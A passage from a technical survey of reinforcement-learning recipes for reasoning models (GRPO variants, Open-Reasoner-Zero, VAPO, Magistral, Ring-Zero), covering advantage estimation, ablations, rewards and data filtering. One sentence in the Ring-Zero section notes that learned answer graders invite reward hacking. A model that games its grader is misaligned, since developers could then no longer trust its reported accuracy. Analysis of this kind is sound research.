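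Their own variant doubles the advantage of correct responses whenever fewer than half of a group's responses are correct. It raised the averages to 39.6 and 46.9. Dr. GRPO does the opposite, removing the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. The baselines here do not include Dr. GRPO, and the benefit reported for Dr. GRPO was shorter wrong answers at about the same accuracy.

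## Open-Reasoner-Zero and VAPO: keeping the value model

DeepSeek dropped the value model because it takes extra memory and because its early predictions about a long response mean little. Two projects kept it. StepFun and Tsinghua University released Open-Reasoner-Zero in February 2025, a month before DAPO, and trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO. In April, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) described ByteDance's heavily modified PPO, which reached 60 on AIME 2024 from the same 32B base model that DAPO had trained to 50. Both teams found that PPO fails on long responses with its usual settings. Open-Reasoner-Zero changes a few settings and leaves out most of the optional parts, while VAPO makes seven changes.

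### What a value model might add

Because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, it reinforces even repetitive text if the final answer is right. The StepFun team argues in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* that this can misdirect training and eventually make it collapse. A value model makes a new prediction at every token, so in principle its predictions can show where a response goes wrong. With the first release, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) published a token-by-token picture of these predictions for a bad, repetitive response and took it as a sign that the value model had learned to assign credit. A later comparison in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* shows that PPO gives repetitive tokens more negative advantages than GRPO does.

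How much a value model can do here depends on how PPO turns its predictions into advantages.

### Generalized advantage estimation and the choice of λ

Let $s_t$ be the question plus the response up to token $t$, and let $V(s_t)$ be the value model's prediction of the final reward at that point. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the temporal-difference error, which is the change in the prediction that one token brings about, plus any reward for that token. It then adds up the errors from token $t$ to the end of the response, with weights that shrink with distance:

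$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Open-Reasoner-Zero gives a single reward $R$ after the last token and nothing before it. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, all the weights are 1 and the sum becomes

$$A_t = \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + \big[V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})\big] + \dots + \big[R - V(s_{T-1})\big] = R - V(s_t)$$

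The intermediate predictions are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel, and only the final reward and the prediction just before the token remain.

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the usual default, the terms no longer cancel. The reward enters only through the last error, so its weight in a token's advantage is $0.95^{1000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-23}$ when the token is 1,000 positions before the end, and only 0.006 at 100 positions. Almost all of the advantage comes from changes in the value model's predictions over roughly the next 20 tokens, since $1/(1-0.95) = 20$.

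That would be fine if the predictions were accurate. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of success until it writes a token with a mistake, which cuts the chance to 20%. With $\lambda = 0$ and perfect predictions, the token gets an advantage of $0.2 - 0.7 = -0.5$ every time. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets $-0.7$ when the response fails and $+0.3$ in the one case out of five when the response succeeds. The average is also $-0.5$, but estimating it takes many samples. A small $\lambda$ therefore makes the advantages less noisy but more dependent on the value model being right.

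PPO normally uses these quantities to train the value model too, with the target $A_t + V(s_t)$, which at $\lambda = 1$ is just $R$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, far from the end of the response, the target consists almost entirely of the value model's own predictions for slightly later tokens. If those predictions are wrong, the value model learns to repeat its own errors, and information about the outcome spreads back from the end only a short stretch at a time.

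The discount $\gamma$, by contrast, changes the goal of training. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.37 at the start of the response if the answer comes after 1,000 tokens, and 0.00005 if it comes after 10,000. The StepFun team found that values below 1 made the model end its responses early, because earlier rewards are discounted less.

With $\lambda = 1$, the prediction $V(s_t)$ is a baseline like the one in the derivation of Dr. GRPO. It depends only on the text before token $t$, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. The team's case for PPO overlooks this. A low prediction inside a repetitive loop also doesn't make the loop's advantages more negative. If the response fails, a token where the value model predicted 0.6 gets an advantage of $-0.6$, while a token deep in the loop, where it predicted 0.1, gets $-0.1$. The more negative advantages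 that the team measured may come from questions on which every response failed, since GRPO's advantages are then zero. The value model in this setup can steady the training, but the policy still has to learn which tokens to avoid from the final rewards of many responses.

### The recipe

Open-Reasoner-Zero's training set has 129,000 problems, 57,000 from the first release and 72,000 added later, according to the project's model card, *Open Reasoner Zero 7B* (2025). The mathematics problems come from AIME papers up to 2023, MATH, a competition forum and several public collections. The team also wrote programs to generate logic puzzles and other reasoning problems. It excluded proofs and other problems that a simple rule can't check. It also used a language model to estimate difficulty and removed problems with extreme pass rates.

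At each step, the model answers 128 questions 64 times each, for a total of 8,192 responses. The policy gets one update on that batch and the value model gets 12. The reward is 1 if the text inside the answer tags matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. There is no separate format reward, but an answer outside the tags earns nothing. The training also omits the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a term that some developers add to keep a model's samples varied.

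The last 100 training steps of the 32B model used only 13,000 hard problems from the full set. According to the Open-Reasoner-Zero model card, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 41% to about 48% during these steps. This gain, which followed a change of data, is comparable to the largest single gain in DAPO's table. But the team reports no run that spent the same 100 steps on ordinary problems, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the harder problems and how much from further training.

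### The ablations

The comparison of $\lambda = 1$ with $\lambda = 0.95$ lasted about 200 steps. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward rose quickly and responses gradually got longer, while with 0.95 the reward rose much more slowly and response length collapsed. The responses were only about 300 to 1,200 tokens long, far shorter than in the main runs, but even $0.95^{300}$ is only about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

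On the 7B model, the team tried a KL penalty in the loss, a KL penalty subtracted from the reward, and no KL penalty. Both penalties slowed learning, and response length grew best without one. An early version of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports a similar test on a Llama 3.1 model that had already been instruction-tuned and further fine-tuned, where $\lambda = 1$ with no KL loss was again the most stable combination. That run is not zero RL, but it suggests that the preference is not specific to Qwen models. The 7B comparison lasted only about 200 steps, which is too short to show whether a model trained without a penalty becomes unstable later. The main runs stayed stable for about 1,000 steps, which is somewhat reassuring.

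To test the effect of data scale, the team compared training on the 57,000 problems of the first release with training on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Reward and length levelled off early on MATH but kept rising on the larger set. If these runs used the main batch of 128 questions, their 600 steps made about ten passes through MATH and fewer than one and a half through the larger set. The larger set was also more varied, so the difference may not be due to the number of problems alone. In another test, training on English problems alone was more stable and gave better results than training on English and Chinese together. The team still released the mixed set because it expected it to be useful for a wider range of tasks.

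The early version also varied the number of questions, responses per question and updates per batch. Training on-policy, with only one update before sampling new responses, gave higher reward and longer responses than making several updates on the same batch.

The StepFun team also describes "step moments", when reward and response length suddenly jump. Near step 680, three curves began to rise faster at once: the training reward, the average response length, and the average length of correct responses that contained a word such as "wait", "recheck" or "however". The team had no explanation. Correct responses with such words were longer than average throughout training, but a longer text is more likely to contain them anyway, so the difference is weak evidence that re-examination helped.

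The team shows only one run per setting. That is enough to show that a setting can work, but not to rank settings whose curves lie close together or to show that a jump near step 680 would happen again. The curves for $\lambda$ separate so sharply that chance is an unlikely explanation, and DeepSeek's own small comparison also found PPO much worse at $\lambda = 0.95$ than at 1. The team also used the same recipe on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and reward and length rose in all four, which is better evidence of reliability than any single curve.

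### How plain the plain PPO is

The StepFun team concludes that "vanilla PPO" is stable without further modifications. The loss function indeed has no added terms, but several of the recipe's other choices stabilise training.

The most important choice is to make a single policy update per batch. The model being updated is still the one that sampled the responses, so the importance ratio is 1 for every token, apart from small numerical differences, and clipping has no effect. Open-Reasoner-Zero sets $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but any other value would give practically the same update, and the problem that led DAPO to raise its upper clipping limit can't arise. The update is therefore a simple policy gradient with a learned baseline. The team's comparison of on-policy and off-policy training shows that using a single update matters.

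The large batch also helps, because advantages are noisy at $\lambda = 1$ and averaging over 8,192 responses removes much of the noise. R1-Zero used 512 responses per step, so if responses were independent, Open-Reasoner-Zero's gradient would have about a quarter of the random error. The team similarly says that a large volume of data makes variance less of a concern. The 12 updates per batch help the value model keep up with the policy. Removing problems with extreme pass rates before training does some of what DAPO's dynamic sampling does during training.

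Another team could use the words "plain PPO" for something very different, and the VAPO team did:

| Setting | *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Plain PPO in *VAPO* | Full VAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ for the value model | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| $\lambda$ for the policy | 1 | 0.95 | Depends on response length |
| Questions × responses per batch | 128 × 64 | 8,192 × 1 | 512 × 16 |
| Policy updates per batch | 1 | 16 | 16 |
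| Upper clipping limit | 1.2, with no effect | 1.2 | 1.28 |

The plain PPO baseline in VAPO scored 5% on AIME 2024. This is evidence against the combination of settings used in that baseline, but Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48% with PPO shows that the failure doesn't extend to PPO in general.

The on-policy approach uses more samples. *VAPO* reports 5,000 gradient updates, which at 16 updates per batch comes to about 2.6 million responses, not counting those used to prepare the value model. A thousand steps of Open-Reasoner-Zero use about 8.2 million.

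### Why value models fail on long responses

ByteDance researchers had diagnosed the failure a month before VAPO. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, began with two habits from training on human preferences: they set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and used a trained reward model as the starting point for the value model. With Qwen2.5-32B, this version of PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, and responses got much shorter as soon as training began. (The model had first been fine-tuned on a few dozen examples to teach it the answer format, so this was not strictly zero RL.)

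They attribute the early damage to using a reward model as the value model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to give an unfinished one a low score that rises as the text fills out. As a value model, it therefore predicts values that are too low early in a response. Each temporal-difference error measures the change from one prediction to the next, so the rising predictions make these errors too high on average, and they add up to inflated advantages for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted advantages by position, and they argue that it led the model to favour early tokens and cut its responses short. *GRPO-λ* (2025) lists the same mismatch between reward and value models among the difficulties of training a value model, which helps only if its predictions are reasonably accurate.

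The first remedy is value pretraining. Before training the policy, the developers hold it fixed, sample responses from it and train the value model on the actual final rewards. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the value model's loss fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly, which they interpret as the model learning which tokens lead to success. They tried 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining, which led to AIME scores of 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1 after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They chose 100 pretraining steps and suspected that more would cause overfitting.

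The second remedy uses two values of $\lambda$. The value model learns with $\lambda = 1$, so its target is the real outcome, while the policy's advantages use a smaller $\lambda$ to reduce noise. With the value model's $\lambda$ fixed at 1 and responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, the policy's $\lambda$ had a large effect:

| $\lambda$ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
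| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

GRPO scored 35.8 under the same limit, so the setting that Open-Reasoner-Zero recommends came last in this comparison. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Open-Reasoner-Zero used the same $\lambda$ to train the value model and the policy, so its comparison can't show which of them 0.95 harms. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that 0.95 harms the value model's training but helps the policy if the value model is accurate. Open-Reasoner-Zero's large on-policy batches may also have made the noise at $\lambda = 1$ less harmful.

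This also indicates when a value model is worth using. At $\lambda = 1$, it only supplies a baseline, which GRPO gets from the group's mean with almost no extra computation, and DeepSeek found that the two methods performed similarly at that setting. A value model can improve credit assignment within a response only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

### What VAPO adds

VAPO keeps both remedies, with 50 steps of value pretraining, and makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the response. The weights in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly the number of tokens the estimate looks ahead. VAPO makes this number proportional to the length:

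$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda_{\text{policy}}} = \alpha l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

For a 1,000-token response, the rule sets $\lambda = 0.98$ and the advantage estimate extends about 50 tokens ahead; for a 10,000-token response, it sets $\lambda = 0.998$ and the estimate extends about 500. *VAPO* justifies the rule on the grounds that a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 reduces the weight of the reward to practically nothing after 100 tokens. But even under the new rule, the reward's weight at the first token is $(1 - 1/\alpha l)^l$, which is close to $e^{-20}$, or 2 in a billion, for long responses. The outcome therefore still has almost no direct effect on how the first tokens are trained. The estimate extends over 5% of the response's length, whatever that length is, and depends on the value model for the rest.

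Another addition is an imitation term. VAPO takes the correct responses in a batch and raises their log-probability directly, as in supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} - 0.1 \cdot \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{o_i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q_i, o_{i,<t})$$

where $N_+$ is the number of tokens in all the correct responses. The aim is to get more out of rare successes on hard questions. Unlike an advantage, though, this push doesn't shrink when success was expected, so it also reinforces routine answers to easy questions. That may be one reason why VAPO's entropy fell below DAPO's late in training. The term is a form of supervised learning, but the examples are the model's own responses, so it brings in no outside demonstrations.

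The remaining changes are DAPO's raised upper clipping limit and token-level loss, and sampling 16 responses to each of 512 questions instead of one response to each of 8,192.

Unlike DAPO's cumulative table, VAPO's ablation removes one change at a time from the full system.

| Configuration | AIME 2024, avg@32 | Loss compared with full VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 | |
| Without value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
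| Without separate values of $\lambda$ | 33 | 27 |
| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 | 15 |
| Without the raised clip | 46 | 14 |
| Without the token-level loss | 53 | 7 |
| Without the imitation term | 54 | 6 |
| Without repeated sampling per question | 55 | 5 |
| Plain PPO | 5 | 55 |

The individual losses add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55 that separate full VAPO from plain PPO. The changes therefore depend on one another, and the losses in the last column aren't each change's share of the improvement. Without value pretraining, the other six changes add only 6 points to plain PPO's score. Removing any one of the three changes that concern the value model and $\lambda$ lowers the score more than removing any of the others, as one would expect if VAPO's advantage estimates depend on the value model's predictions. The table doesn't show that every PPO run needs value pretraining,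 because VAPO's value model started from a reward model and pretraining corrects the bias that this creates.

DAPO's raised clip matters much more in VAPO than it did in DAPO, where adding it gained 2 points. Both used the same base model, so the difference shows how much a technique's benefit depends on the other techniques used with it.

VAPO reports three runs of the full system, all with peak scores of 60 to 61. Most projects at this scale report fewer repeats, and these repeats make the losses of 5 to 7 points more believable. But VAPO reports no repeats for the ablated versions, which may vary more because some are less stable. The scores are also peaks on the test problems, and taking the best point of a noisy curve slightly inflates every configuration's score.

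The comparison with DAPO is less clear-cut than the ablation. The VAPO team describes the experimental settings as identical but does not say which problems it trained on. VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many updates, but that count excludes the computation needed to run and train the value model. The value model also started from a reward model, whose training data the paper doesn't describe. The policy was trained without worked examples, but its advantages were calculated using a model that had prior training.

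Interest in value models has grown since. *Start Classifying* (2026) describes value pretraining and VAPO's other refinements as common additions to PPO for reasoning. In the experiments of *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), methods with a value model learned more from the same number of samples than methods without one on six mathematics benchmarks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2. The tasks involved many actions and ran so long that the company had to cut each attempt into pieces, which made GRPO's comparison of whole attempts harder to use.

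## Magistral: reinforcement learning on a company's own model

Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and VAPO all started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In June 2025, Mistral AI reported using reinforcement learning to train its own model, Mistral Medium 3, without reasoning examples from DeepSeek or anyone else. The resulting model, Magistral Medium, scored 73.6% on AIME 2024, up from 26.8% for Mistral Medium 3 (both averaged over 64 attempts per problem). Mistral used GRPO with most of DAPO's changes, so *Magistral* contributes more to the engineering than to the algorithm. It also reports several ideas that failed.

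### The starting checkpoint

The paper describes testing how far pure reinforcement learning can go "on a large base model", but it lists the starting checkpoint as Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which Mistral had already tuned to follow instructions. The run was therefore not zero RL, although Mistral skipped the cold start.

An instruction-tuned model already answers the question, follows formatting directions and stops when it has finished, while R1-Zero had to learn much of this from its reward. Medium 3 also solved 91.0% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, before the run began. *Magistral* doesn't describe the instruction-tuning data, which may well have included worked solutions to mathematics problems. The run is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without first imitating long reasoning, but it doesn't show what would have happened if training had started from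 Mistral's base model.

R1-Zero started from the DeepSeek-V3 base model and improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a gain of 55 points. The Magistral paper's comparison makes this gain look like 32 points, against Magistral's 47, because it lists R1-Zero next to the finished DeepSeek-V3 chat model, which scored 39.2%.

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, did have a cold start. Before any reinforcement learning, Mistral fine-tuned Mistral Small 3 Instruct on Magistral Medium's outputs. It used correct responses from Medium's training run, leaving out the early steps, when the chains of thought were still short. It added Medium's responses to prompts from two public collections and made 10% of the data ordinary instruction examples. Small is the model whose weights Mistral released with the paper, so the released model does not show what reinforcement learning alone produces.

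### The reward

A response must pass a format check before its answer is graded. It must open with its reasoning inside a single pair of tags, and the answer that follows must contain a boxed result for a mathematics problem or a marked code block for a programming problem. A response that fails the check gets a reward of 0 and no further grading. One that passes gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct.

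For mathematics, a rule-based checker puts the model's answer and the reference answer into a standard form before comparing them, so it can accept equal expressions that are written differently. DAPO had avoided that problem by rewriting its questions to have integer answers. For code, a program must pass all of 20 randomly chosen tests, which are the same for every response in a group. Otherwise GRPO could reinforce one program over another just because its tests were easier.

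A response also earns a bonus of 0.1 if its reasoning and answer are in the same language as the question, and a length penalty grows from 0 to 0.1 as the response nears the cut-off. The penalty has the same shape as DAPO's but is much milder. At its maximum, it equals a ninth of the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, compared with half in DAPO.

### The changes to GRPO

With $\rho_{i,t}$ as the importance ratio, Mistral's objective is

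$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\hat{A}_i\right)\right], \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{(r_i-\mu)-m}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the centred rewards $r_i - \mu$ across the minibatch. A minibatch is the set of responses that goes into one update. The centred rewards in each group sum to zero, so $m$ is zero whenever the minibatch contains whole groups. In effect, Mistral subtracts the group's mean and divides by the same $s$ for every question in the minibatch.

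| Setting | DAPO | Magistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None | None |
| Loss averaged over | All tokens in the group | All tokens in the group |
| Advantages divided by | Standard deviation of the group | Standard deviation of the minibatch |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.28, adjusted during the run |
| Groups with identical rewards | Dropped | Dropped |
| Updates per batch | 16 | 1 |

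The shared divisor matters more with Mistral's reward than with a plain right-or-wrong one. In a minibatch with two questions, one that the model answers correctly in 8 of 16 responses and one that it answers correctly in 1 of 16, the divisor $s$ is about 0.35. A correct response gets an advantage of 1.3 on the first question and 2.4 on the second. GRPO, which divides by each group's own standard deviation, would give 1.0 and 3.9. Suppose that all 16 responses to a third question are correct, but one mixes languages and misses the bonus. The rewards differ, so the group stays in the batch. GRPO would give that response an advantage of −3.9, a penalty large enough for a serious error, because its division removes the size of the reward difference. With a divisor of 0.35, the advantage is about −0.3.

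The paper doesn't make this argument. Mistral compared dividing by the minibatch's standard deviation, dividing by the group's, and not dividing at all, and saw no significant difference in accuracy or in the growth of response length. Liu and colleagues, who also recommend combining the group mean with a batch-wide divisor, found that dividing by the group's standard deviation did harm mainly when the training problems were easy. Mistral had filtered out the easy problems, which may explain why it saw no effect.

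The same study's results support Mistral's raised clip, but not its token-level loss, for models that had already been through post-training, as Medium 3 had. Mistral adopted the token-level loss without reporting a test of it.

Mistral changed $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ by hand during the run to keep entropy steady. For Magistral Small it used 0.3, because the cold start had left the model's responses much less varied. Mistral also told the model in the system prompt to think as casually and at as much length as it wanted, and found that this wording increased entropy and improved exploration.

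### Asynchronous training

Sampling takes much of the computation in this kind of training, and Mistral found that the longest responses could take five times as long as the shortest. If every processor waits for the last response before the model is updated, many sit idle. Training on the first responses to finish and discarding the rest would avoid this, but it would fill the batches with short responses.

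Mistral divides the training work among three groups of machines. Generators sample responses continuously, verifiers compute the rewards, and trainers update the model as soon as enough scored responses have arrived. The trainers then send the new weights to the generators, which takes less than five seconds, and the generators load them without waiting for responses in progress to finish. Several successive versions of the model may therefore generate parts of the same long response.

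A language model stores intermediate results for the tokens so far (the key-value cache) to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. After the weights change, these stored results are slightly inconsistent with the new weights because they come from an older version of the model. Mistral found that it did not need to recompute them, and suggests that this may be because the loss function already corrects for outdated samples.

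Asynchronous training also allows clipping to have an effect in Mistral's system. Many tokens come from earlier versions of the model, so their importance ratios can differ from 1 even at the first update. Clipping had no effect in Open-Reasoner-Zero, which also made one update per batch.

Samples become more outdated as the number of responses in progress grows relative to the batch size. With 4,096 in progress and batches of 1,024, the model is updated about four times while a typical response is being written. Mistral tested the effects by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 4,096 responses in progress, varying the number of responses per batch and per update. With one update per batch, batch sizes above 1,024 gave similar rewards for the same number of questions, but training was less stable at 1,024. Splitting a batch of 8,192 into more than two updates reduced the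 reward. For its main runs, Mistral therefore made one update per batch and kept the number of responses in progress to at most twice the batch size.

DAPO made 16 updates per batch without this trouble. The two results are compatible because DAPO's responses were fresh when the updates started, while Mistral's were already partly out of date. Mistral's test is also limited because the small model had first been through supervised fine-tuning, and the curves show reward on the training problems, which the DAPO team had found to be a poor predictor of held-out accuracy.

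Mistral trained Magistral Medium in stages. As the model improved, Mistral removed problems the model always solved and added harder ones. It raised the response length at which the penalty begins from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. Longer responses use more memory, so Mistral also cut the batch from about 8,000 responses to 4,000 and then 2,000. Someone repeating the run would need to know when to make each change, as well as the settings.

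Mistral considers longer responses the main source of the improvement. Its evidence comes from a separate run on the 24B model. Researchers found the two directions in which the weights had moved most during training, shifted the final weights along them, and sampled 8,192 responses at each point. The reward rose with the logarithm of average response length between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. But shifting the weights changes more than length, so this relationship doesn't show that longer responses cause the improvement.

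### Filtering the problems twice

Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems. It removed proofs, multi-part questions and others that a program can't check reliably, which left 501,000, and turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. A difficulty filter then cut the set to 38,000.

Mistral first filtered problems by difficulty using Mistral Large 2, an older model without long reasoning. It sampled 16 solutions per problem, then dropped the problems the model always solved and those it never solved. This method can't distinguish very hard problems from those with a wrong reference answer, because a weak model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of cases. Dropping both kinds removes the problems that a stronger model could learn most from later in training.

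So Mistral used the first selection only to train a 24B model with reinforcement learning, and had that model grade the difficulty of the entire original collection again. If the stronger model solves the same problem 30% of the time, it has only a 0.3% chance of failing all 16 attempts. The second pass again dropped the easiest problems and those still unsolved. It also dropped problems on which most of the 16 responses agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference, since the reference was probably wrong. This last rule must also remove some problems whose reference is correct but on which the model reliably makes the same mistake.

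*Magistral* calls the second pass crucial but reports no training run on the data from a single pass. The sampling also takes considerable compute, since 16 responses for each of 501,000 problems comes to eight million, about as many as Open-Reasoner-Zero used in a thousand training steps.

Mistral prepared 35,000 programming problems, some in both Python and C++ versions. It ran the available solutions on all the tests and discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. When the solutions agreed with one another but not with the expected output, it corrected the test.

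### What did not help

Programming rewards are sparse, because a program that passes 19 of 20 tests earns no more for correctness than one that passes none. Mistral tried training a 24B model for 250 steps with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed. This discarded only a third as much data, because fewer groups had identical rewards. But the final score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, was 2% lower, and response length grew more slowly. Mistral suspects that partial credit rewards some solutions that are simply wrong.

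The effect of an entropy bonus depended on the data. A 3B model's entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was only mathematics, but the same coefficient made entropy rise out of control when the data also included code. Adjusting the upper clip controlled entropy in both cases. Mistral also tried to control entropy with a KL penalty, including a version whose reference was a moving average of the model's recent weights, but found that the penalty mostly hindered training.

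### Vision, tool use and instructions

Medium 3 could already interpret images, and it got better at answering questions about them after reinforcement learning on text alone, which could have weakened that ability. Its score rose by 5 points to 70% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, and by 12 points to 52.1% on a harder version that puts the question itself in the image. Most of the gain came on scientific questions, which require much reasoning in text once the model has interpreted the image.

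On Mistral's internal test of function calling, in which a model must write correct requests to outside software, the score rose from 87.2 to 87.4. On the company's version of IFEval, a test of following instructions, it rose from 86.8 to 87.4. These changes are too small to count as improvements, but they show no sign of damage. The model was instruction-tuned and already had these skills, so the results don't suggest that a base model would acquire them from training on mathematics and code.

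Reasoning gains carried over between mathematics and code. Training the 24B model only on mathematics raised its LiveCodeBench score from 22.7% to 38.3%, compared with 42.7% after training only on code. Training only on code raised its AIME 2024 score from 32.2% to 49.7%, compared with 62.5% after training only on mathematics.

### Mistral's later reasoning models

Mistral kept its version of GRPO but went back to the warm-up. *Magistral Small 1.2*, Mistral AI's model card for the September 2025 update, still describes fine-tuning on Magistral Medium's responses followed by reinforcement learning. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) made a larger change in *Ministral 3*. They trained reasoning models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters from pretrained checkpoints instead of instruction-tuned ones, but fine-tuned them on reasoning examples before using the Magistral recipe.

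The reinforcement learning now had two phases. The first covered mathematics, code and questions about images. In the second, which covered general requests, a language model judged each response against a list of criteria. The team also raised the maximum response length from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens because too many responses were reaching the limit. Finally, they trained the model on preferences between pairs of responses.

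After a cold start of ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning examples, the smallest model, at 3B parameters, repeated itself and sometimes never stopped generating. The team instead trained it to match the token probabilities of Magistral Small 1.2, which made it less verbose and made the later reinforcement learning more stable. Magistral Small had learned from Magistral Medium, so a model trained without a cold start again supplied the reasoning for later cold starts, as R1-Zero had for R1. *Ministral 3* reports no run that skipped the fine-tuning, and Mistral already had a stronger teacher for these small models, so its use of a cold start doesn't show that it found reinforcement learning alone inadequate for large models.

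In March 2026, Mistral merged its line of reasoning models into Mistral Small 4, a general model with adjustable reasoning effort. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) compares the length of the model's reasoning with that of the Magistral models but doesn't explain how Mistral trained it.

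## Ring-Zero: the same approach at a trillion parameters

Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO used models with at most 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's model. In July 2026, Tang and colleagues reported zero RL on Ant Group's Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which is larger than DeepSeek's model and has a trillion parameters. They also trained a version with 104 billion parameters. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024.

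Both are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many sub-networks (experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token, so only 63 billion parameters are active per token in the larger model and 7.4 billion in the smaller one. DeepSeek-V3-Base is also a mixture-of-experts model, but most reproductions used Qwen2.5 models, which are dense, so every parameter is active for every token.

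To save computation, the team ran all its ablations on the 104B model. The trillion-parameter run shows that the complete recipe can work at that size, but not which parts of it are necessary there.

### The four stages

1. Reinforcement learning from the base model. The limit on response length starts at 4,000 tokens and doubles every 800 steps until it reaches 64,000.
2. Self-distillation. The stage 1 model answers each question several times, and the team keeps the shortest correct response. The model then removes the parts of that response it considers redundant. The team fine-tunes the original base model on the results.
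3. More reinforcement learning, from the self-distilled model, with a sample-level loss and no KL penalty.
4. Reinforcement learning on three tiers of difficulty, with limits of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each tier has its own system prompt, so a user can later choose how long the model reasons.

The reward was 1 for the right format plus 1 for a correct answer. A program checked the answers at first. When the problems became harder and their answers could take many forms, a Qwen3 model compared each response with the reference answer instead. DeepSeek had avoided learned graders for reasoning because of reward hacking, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often the Qwen3 grader was wrong.

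### An objective that keeps every token

The first stage uses an objective from the Chinese company MiniMax. In early zero-RL experiments, MiniMax found that GRPO failed to produce long reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) attributes this to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" had low probabilities in the base model, so their importance ratios passed the upper limit after the first update on a batch, and they contributed nothing to later updates. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch and found that raising the limit, as DAPO does, helped too little.

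MiniMax's solution, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO, where IS stands for importance sampling), caps the ratio instead of discarding the token. In Ring-Zero, the first-stage objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,5)\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

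The stop-gradient operator, sg, means that training treats the capped ratio as a fixed weight. The advantages are GRPO's.

Within the clipping range, a token's gradient is $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ in GRPO as well, so the two methods differ only outside that range. For a token that had probability 0.01 at sampling and has a positive advantage, DAPO removes the gradient once the probability passes 0.0128. In Ring-Zero, the token still gets a gradient at 0.03, with a weight of 3, and from 0.05 upwards the weight stays at 5. The cap therefore limits the token's weight in each update but doesn't stop its probability from rising further within the same batch. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the cap as adding some bias to reduce variance.

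MiniMax also tested CISPO on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's training data, and it matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps.

Ring-Zero splits each batch into 16 updates at first and 8 later. Its KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.0001, a tenth of R1-Zero's. The team replaces the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, as DeepSeek did.

### Two engines with the same weights

Most large projects use one program to sample responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Ring-Zero uses SGLang for sampling and Megatron for training. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. As a result, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which is called the training-inference mismatch.

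Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out how such a difference affects the importance ratio. Let $p$ be the probability of a sampled token in the training engine and $q$ its probability in the sampling engine. Then

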